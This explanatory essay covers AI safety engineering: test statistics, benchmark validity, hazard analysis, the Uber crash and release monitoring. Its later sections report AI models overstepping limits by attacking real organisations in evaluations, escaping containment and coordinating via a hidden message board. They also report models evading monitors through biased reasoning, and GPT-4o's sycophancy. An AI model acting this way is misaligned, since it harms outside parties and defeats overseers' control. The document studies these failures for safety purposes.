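In outside evaluations, version 1 of the Epic sepsis model performed anywhere from worse than chance to fairly well, depending on where it was tested. Distribution shift probably explains part of this spread, because hospitals differ in their patients, the tests doctors order and how promptly nurses record vital signs, and a model with fixed coefficients cannot adjust to these differences. Training version 2 on each hospital's own records should reduce the shift, but its results still varied considerably between institutions.

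Shift can make a model less useful even if its AUC stays the same. In the earlier example, 50 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis and about three in ten alerts were correct. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model would still flag 80 per cent of those patients and 10 per cent of everyone else, giving 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones. About 7 per cent of alerts would be correct, and staff on that ward could reasonably conclude that the alerts are worthless.

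A deployer therefore needs to test the system on its own cases before relying on it, and watch for shifts afterwards. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from an American research organisation, describes how some government agencies handed all their data to a supplier and kept none back for a test. It also describes a British case from 2014, in which voice recognition software checked visa applicants' English exams for cheating. The government did not understand how often the software was wrong. It cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

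### How much testing rules out a rare failure

Common errors appear quickly in a test of reasonable size, but rare ones are much harder to rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

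(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n is about 3/p. To show that an agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 10,000, its provider would need about 30,000 test payments without a mistake.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p set at that rate, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

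That distance assumes no deaths during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 500 years and 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Less serious harms are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched that rate.

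The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive. A million miles on dry, empty roads would be poor evidence of safety on city streets in the rain. The assumption of constant risk does not hold for software that people attack deliberately, because attackers look for the inputs that cause failures.

It also assumes that the car stays the same. Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the earlier miles are evidence about the earlier software. Engineers can carry some of that evidence forward if they can show what the update does and doesn't affect. This is difficult with learned components, since retraining may change behaviour anywhere. The imaginary fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month, so with monthly updates no version would come near 275 million.

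*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists, objects that this approach considers only a car's mileage. Every developer of such a car takes many precautions, which give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. The writer and several colleagues prefer to ask by how much driving increases that confidence.

Engineers' prior confidence can make a large difference to what they conclude from road testing. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it is three times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they could be more than 99 per cent confident of the lower rate. The objection is a good one, but the calculation depends heavily on whether the engineers had good grounds for their initial 90 per cent. Kalra and Paddock also wanted other evidence,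 including simulation and focused tests of hardware and software, because road testing alone could not settle whether a car was safe.

### What Waymo's record can show

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven almost the distance in that calculation. It reports over 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused injury and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, whoever was at fault.

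The evidence on injuries is strong. The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. There were far fewer severe crashes. In the figures to the end of March, Waymo put the reduction at 94 per cent, or 47 crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Even if the cars had been lucky and 9 would have been more typical, the reduction would still be more than 80 per cent.

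At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish Waymo's cars from average drivers. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

The total combines miles driven in several cities over a period of years, and it can't establish the safety of the software now on the road. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single unchanged version would need more than 16 months to reach 275 million. The cars had driven only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by the end of March, so the total greatly overstates how much evidence there is for that city. Analysts cite another limitation, that the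 cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

Field data also arrive too late to justify the first release. Waymo describes its crash figures as a retrospective check and uses a separate method to decide whether its system is ready. The figures are good evidence that the company's decisions have turned out well on these roads so far, but much weaker evidence about a new city or another company's cars.

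### What benchmark scores measure

Miles and crashes are easier to define than the qualities developers of language models have to test for, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Developers mostly test for these qualities with benchmarks. A benchmark has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the quality named in its title. Psychologists cannot measure a personality trait directly, so they need evidence that a questionnaire's scores reflect it.

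*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12 per cent took their questions only from easily available datasets.

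Benchmarks that reuse questions for convenience can leave important skills untested. Some take problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle the large numbers in a company's accounts.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model that scores 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a rival's score of 82 per cent may be higher only by chance. A buyer who sees only a ranking would still choose the rival.

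The review includes no papers after 2024 and leaves out companies' private tests. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review does not show that any particular score is wrong, but only about half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed. That makes these benchmarks a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

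One way to get such evidence is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, their scores should correlate with each other, and less strongly with scores on tests of something else. This comparison can expose a benchmark that measures something different from the others, but it can't show that the shared ability is the one a deployer needs.

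### Consistency

An average score also does not show whether a model is reliable on any given task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions cover 136 tasks, with four versions of each. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

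Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. Consistency is the more useful comparison for someone who wants an agent to do the same job thousands of times.

The pattern of errors also matters for the 3/p rule. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Running one question a thousand times is therefore very different from running a thousand independent trials. Testers also need to vary the question. Among the 12 best models, when a family of questions caused any failure, usually only one of its four versions did so, and a tester who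 tried a single version could easily have missed it.

The 86 per cent does not estimate how models perform in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which made the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. People answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly without calculators or other tools, but they did not take the 16-answer test. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so a deployer whose system handles only text might expect better results.

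Even a well-designed test may poorly predict how a model behaves in use, because some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do.

### What formal verification proves

Testing can only sample a system's inputs, but formal verification can cover all of them by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. For example, a line of code might set a drug dose to the smaller of the doctor's entry and 10 milligrams. A proof that the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams needs only two cases, whereas testing even a million entries would leave others untried. If the entry is below 10, the dose equals the entry, and otherwise the dose is exactly 10. So no entry can produce a larger dose, provided that the computer runs the code correctly.

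Such proofs used to take a lot of work for real software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. A computer can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

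The proofs establish only the properties they state. One shows that certain test programs built from a library used with RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The programs run one task at a time, and the proof does not cover larger inputs. It also does not show that the library does what its users want, which is a matter for validation.

This progress does not carry over to learned components, even when a learned component wrote the proofs. Engineers could prove that the code running a neural network, which is mostly multiplication and addition, does the arithmetic correctly, but the behaviour that matters comes from the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would first have to state mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how.

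Researchers can prove narrow properties of some trained networks, for example that changing a particular image by less than a certain amount will not alter the network's answer. Such a proof is useful against tampering, but the original answer may still be wrong.

Engineers can get more from proofs by applying them to the ordinary code around a model. In the braking example of Bennaceur and colleagues, a learned component detects pedestrians and ordinary code controls the brakes. A proof could establish that the code always applies the brakes after a detection, but not that the component will detect every pedestrian. A bank could also prove that its software never releases an agent's payment above £100 without a person's approval, whatever the model produces. For payments of £100 or less, the bank would still have to rely on testing.

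## Safety as a property of the whole system

A bank can prove that its software never releases a large payment without approval and still pay a fraudster, because the employee who approves payments may get 200 requests a day and click yes to all of them. The software meets its specification and the procedure has an approval step, but together they don't prevent the fraudulent payment.

Safety engineers have long argued that many accidents arise from the system as a whole. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, wrote in 1984 that failure is normal behaviour for a complex system, in that the design allows it. The designers would probably have changed the design if they had foreseen the failure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, notes that accidents can happen without any component failing, and she attributes these to the way components interact. Kroll and colleagues build on both and call safety an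 emergent property. It arises from how the parts are arranged, so testing them separately cannot establish that the system is safe.

### Intended behaviour and harm

Khlaaf distinguishes between meeting a requirement, which means doing what people want from the system, and safety, which means not harming people or things around it. In her example of a self-driving car approaching a turn, the system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A driver braking at that rate loses about 4.5 miles per hour every second. A car that cuts sharply across traffic to reach its lane meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

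Engineers find the safety requirement by asking what harm the car could do while doing its job. Khlaaf argues that AI developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended never ask this question. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) similarly object that a 2016 survey of AI safety research defined an accident as a harmful result the designer did not have in mind, which leaves out designs that benefit their owner while harming other people. They mention Netflix, whose contest to improve its film recommendations led to a lawsuit over subscribers' private viewing records.

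### Why component failure rates mislead

Hardware engineers can often calculate risk from the failure rates of parts. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000. But if two computers run the same faulty program, an input that makes one fail will make the other fail too, so the second computer adds almost no protection.

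Khlaaf calls software failures systematic because they come from the design, and engineers can remove them only by changing that design. In one self-driving system, a coding error produced an undefined number, which caused uncontrolled acceleration. No part had worn out, and the same calculation would produce the same error again.

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often trust manufacturers' low failure probabilities for components, multiply them together, and then ignore the tiny risk they calculate.

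### Hazard analysis step by step

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that arise from interactions. It treats an accident as a failure of control that let the system leave its safe limits. Khlaaf recommends STPA, along with safety cases, for systems whose parts interact in complex ways.

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its email account and payment card so that the agent can order supplies and handle invoices. The analysts first identify losses, the outcomes the firm wants to prevent, which here might be losing money and leaking confidential information. They then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as an unwanted payment that is ready to go out or a draft email to an outsider that contains confidential data.

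The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The owner gives the agent instructions and a budget, and the agent gives commands to the payment software and the email program. Confirmations and replies go back to the agent, but the owner sees only a monthly bank statement. The diagram shows two problems. The owner may not discover a wrong payment for a month, and anyone can email the agent instructions, which it may follow as if they came from the owner.

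After that, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to consider:

| How a command can be unsafe | Paying an invoice | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails to give it | A supplier stops deliveries | Nobody tells a supplier that an order was wrong |
| The agent gives it when it creates a hazard | The firm pays a forged invoice, or pays a real one twice | A competitor receives the firm's price list |
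| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | The firm pays before anyone has checked the goods | The agent confirms an order before the owner approves it |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Payments continue after the firm cancels a subscription | The agent keeps answering another company's automatic replies |

Each unsafe command needs an explanation of how it could happen. The agent could pay an invoice twice if the payment software makes the payment but the confirmation gets lost, because the agent has instructions to retry failed payments. The software handles two valid commands correctly and the agent follows its instructions, so testing each separately would find nothing wrong. Paying a forged invoice would have different causes. For example, a fraudster might write in a supplier's name to announce new bank details, and the agent might then update its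 records.

Finally, the analysts turn the causes into constraints, which are rules that the system must enforce. The payment software could refuse a second payment for the same invoice number, whatever the agent requests. The firm could require an employee to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before new bank details take effect. It could also require the owner to approve every payment, but the analysts would then have to ask whether the owner would read the requests.

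### Operational design domains

Analysing even this small agent could take a long time, because it could buy almost anything from anyone. An operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly, makes the task manageable. If the firm limits the agent to 12 suppliers and £200 per order, the analysts can examine each supplier, and a forged invoice from an unknown company no longer matters, provided the payment software enforces the list.

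The term comes from self-driving cars. Khlaaf proposes extending the idea to all AI systems by describing the field of use, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could come, the groups that might face discrimination, and the assets at stake. Analysts would work through combinations of these. For a skin-cancer classifier, combining race with training data should lead them to ask whether the data include enough images of darker skin.

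A general-purpose model is hard to assess this way because it has no fixed list of uses. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This is sensible, but much of the work would fall on deployers, who know the use but often know little about the model.

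### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the crash.

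The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software changed its label for her several times, from vehicle to unknown object and later to bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

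With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The system did not warn the operator during that second. By the end of it, the braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

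The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, but the wrong labels were errors by ordinary standards, so this is only a partial example of an accident in which every component worked. Engineers expect such errors in an experimental system and need other safeguards to catch them. Uber had removed several of these safeguards, each for a reason that may have seemed sensible on its own.

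The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, but when a British research organisation tested a standard car on a track with a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

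About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record events during a drive. The company had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed the recordings of this operator. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

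Defining an operational design domain helps only if someone also analyses what can go wrong inside it. Uber's domain limited tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, and the car met all of these conditions that night. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it. Uber knew about the hazard but had not designed the software to deal with it.

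The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Raji and Dobbe overstate the finding when they write that the NTSB declared safety culture the official cause. But they are right that news reports concentrated on the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, when failures were to be expected in a system still under development.

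Uber later restored Volvo's braking by changing the frequency of its own radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. It removed the one-second delay and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### Six lessons from earlier disasters

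Kroll and colleagues find similar organisational failings behind disasters in many industries, and argue that AI developers have yet to learn six lessons from them:

- Organisations underestimate risk. Some engineers knew that the space shuttle Challenger's seals could fail in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch.
- Incentives work against safety. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX.
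- Permanent rush uses up safety margins. The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after shortening its overhaul to return it to service sooner.
- Staff hide bad news. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt Silicon Valley Bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in the model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
- Safe components do not make a safe system. At Chernobyl, engineers had made apparently minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records of them, and the accident depended on how the parts interacted.
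- Designers pass difficult decisions down to operators, who then take the blame.

Kroll and colleagues see the same failings in AI companies when benchmark scores stand in for safety and when safety reviewers have no power to stop a release. They also doubt that a company can install a safety culture the way it installs software. In experiments with teams, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine. After the crash, Uber let any employee request a halt to testing. By Kroll and colleagues' reasoning, this will help only if managers have agreed in advance to halt testing when an employee asks.

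### Anthropic's test incidents

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In one kind of exercise, the model must find secret information on a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner firm that built the exercises had left a connection open, and in four incidents models attacked real organisations. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

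Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then gained access to a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026.

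Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. A system-safety analyst would probably have seen them the same way. Nobody had properly checked the most important safeguard, isolation. Live monitoring might also have exposed the problem sooner.

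A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blamed how companies obtain their tests, since all four incidents involved exercises from the same partner.

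In September, Anthropic revised its view and identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it received. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

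The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models that treated the environment as fake were right that it was. The differences between models are more informative, because all of them faced the same kind of exercise and gaps this large are hard to explain without differences in the models.

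### Whether the model is a separate danger

Many alignment researchers hold that a model's own goals and dispositions are a source of danger that an analysis of the surrounding system can miss. The gap between Anthropic's models supports this view, as does the fact that a model, unlike a pump, may search for a way around a safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it also wants Claude to behave well when other layers of defence fail.

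Khlaaf replies that alignment is one kind of system requirement, and that a system with good intentions can still do harm when it meets its requirements. Kroll and colleagues consider alignment, like other efforts to improve components, useful but insufficient. They also reject talk of risk "from AI" itself because they think it distracts from how particular systems cause harm.

System-safety researchers could add that the organisation that trains a model helps shape its dispositions. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward cheating or cannot be solved honestly, contributed to the incidents. By spring 2026 its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings. This looks a lot like the permanent rush that Kroll and colleagues describe. Still, Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning.

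Another of Anthropic's results supports both sides. The company tested whether one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The model's bias had in effect disabled a safeguard, so analysts can't treat a model as just another unreliable part. But the researchers discovered this by studying the model and the monitor together, as system-safety engineers recommend.

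Kroll and colleagues go too far if rejecting risk "from AI" means paying little attention to a model's dispositions. A hazard analysis can list "the model evades a control" as a possible cause, but finding out how readily that happens requires experiments on the model. Good results on alignment tests also can't justify weaker isolation, since Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its own tests before release.

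### Time and judgement

A more practical objection is that analysing a whole system takes too long. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that people often see safety work as a source of cost and delay. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash, and expected to need four to five years to set up a full safety management system. A company that replaces its models every few months may doubt that it can finish an analysis before the system changes.

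The method also relies heavily on judgement. Analysts decide which losses matter, how much to include in the control structure and when to stop looking for causes, so two teams could easily reach different answers. Khlaaf accepts that nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely many AI hazards are. A risk rating that combines severity with likelihood can therefore look more precise than it is.

Defenders of hazard analysis can answer that the alternatives also depend on judgement. Someone has to choose the benchmarks, and Khlaaf notes that the scores computer-security specialists give to threats are also subjective. A written hazard analysis at least lets critics see which choices the analysts made.

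Some of the most useful checks are quick. It would not have taken years to notice that Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or to test whether a supposedly isolated machine could reach the internet. These examples rely on hindsight, so they cannot show how often analysts would find such problems in advance. Some results of an analysis also last longer than test scores. For example, payment software that blocks a second payment on the same invoice will do so whichever model runs the agent.

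## Release, monitoring and rollback

A hazard analysis covers one version of a system under the conditions known at the time, but the system and its conditions soon change. A hospital may retrain its sepsis model, a supplier may replace the model behind an agent, or a ward may start to treat older patients. Engineers therefore need ways to introduce changes cautiously, detect problems once a system is in use, and return to an earlier version.

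### Version records and shadow running

A team can restore an earlier version of an AI system only if it has recorded the training data, trained model, prompts, thresholds and tools that made up that version. It also needs to mark each output with the combination that produced it. If a customer-service agent suddenly starts promising refunds, these records might show that someone edited the prompt but the model hasn't changed. Without them, the team could spend weeks retraining the model unnecessarily. The records can also serve later as evidence of who did what, but they don't detect faults or ensure that the model is good.

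In shadow running, a new version receives live inputs while the old one continues to make the decisions, and staff compare the results. A hospital that tested a retrained sepsis model this way might find, before nurses saw any of the new alerts, that the model doubled the number on one ward. The method catches crashes, broken data feeds and surprising differences on real cases. It cannot show how people will react to the new output, because those who would act on it don't see it. It also works poorly for agents, because once the two versions choose different actions, the live case continues from the old version's action and later steps can't be compared fairly.

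### Release to a few users first

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. It shows how people respond and limits how many a bad version can hurt. Common failures appear quickly, but a small trial can miss rare ones. If a failure occurs in 1 session in 10,000, the chance that it won't appear in 1,000 trial sessions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

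A short trial also misses harm that builds up over months, and the first users may differ from later users. The first users bear the risk for everyone else, often without knowing it, which is a good reason to ask for volunteers when the possible harm is serious.

### Drift and missing outcomes

After release, the easiest thing to watch is the inputs. The population stability index (PSI), a measure familiar from credit scoring, compares the share of cases now in each category with the share in a reference period:

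PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose 80 per cent of the patients in a model's training data were under 75 and 20 per cent were older, but last month's shares were 60 and 40 per cent. The younger group contributes (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8), about 0.058, and the older group contributes (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2), about 0.139. The PSI is therefore about 0.20. Shifts in different categories cannot cancel out, because the difference and the logarithm in each term always have the same sign, so no term can be negative.

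By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a large shift, so 0.20 is worth investigating. The rule works badly for small samples. With ten categories and 100 patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so a small ward would get many false alarms.

The PSI can reveal a new kind of patient, or a failed laboratory feed that has left the software filling in a default value. But it measures changes in the model's inputs, not errors in its outputs. It could rise because more patients are older, even if the model handles older patients well. It could also stay at zero while the model gets worse, for example if a new treatment changes which vital signs precede sepsis but the patients look the same as before. Separate indices for age and temperature would also miss fever becoming more common among the old and rarer among the young, if the overall distributions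 of age and temperature stayed the same.

To find wrong outputs, operators need to know what happened, and they often learn this late or never. A lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and may have replaced the model that approved the loan by then. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A welfare office discovers fraud mainly in the cases it investigates, so its model could miss a whole type of fraud without anyone noticing.

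Operators can fill some of these gaps by paying people to check cases. The welfare office could investigate a small random sample of the applications that its model did not flag, and doctors could review a sample of patient records. But for much of a chatbot's advice, no later event shows whether it was right, so companies use substitutes such as users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o because it relied on misleading ratings. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the update on 24 April, and every user had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical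 praise for almost any idea, and even support for delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described a decade earlier.

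The update's results generally looked good on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published specification for its models explicitly discouraged it.

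Some expert testers, who spent time with each OpenAI model before launch, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, and a larger test group would not have changed that.

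OpenAI monitored the release for two days and by Sunday saw a clear problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and this quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI then changed its process so that faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

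Willison (2025), a software developer, found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails. Such a review can expose faults in how people make decisions, which automatic monitors do not check for. However, someone must first notice the failure, and the organisation under review usually decides what to include. For example, OpenAI's account leaves out how many testers had doubts.

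Some evidence suggests that the company now gives such doubts more weight. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### The 2026 pause and the halt system

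A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, models escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models had set up a message board to work together, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

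OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The new arrangements soon failed in part. On 20 September an agent training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to query an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

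OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the route in two independent layers and abandoned the affected training run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the controls at each stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training has no internet connection, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

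Staff who use a model for their work give it access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation offers much less protection. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. After public release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across accounts. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. OpenAI has published early guidelines for safety cases.

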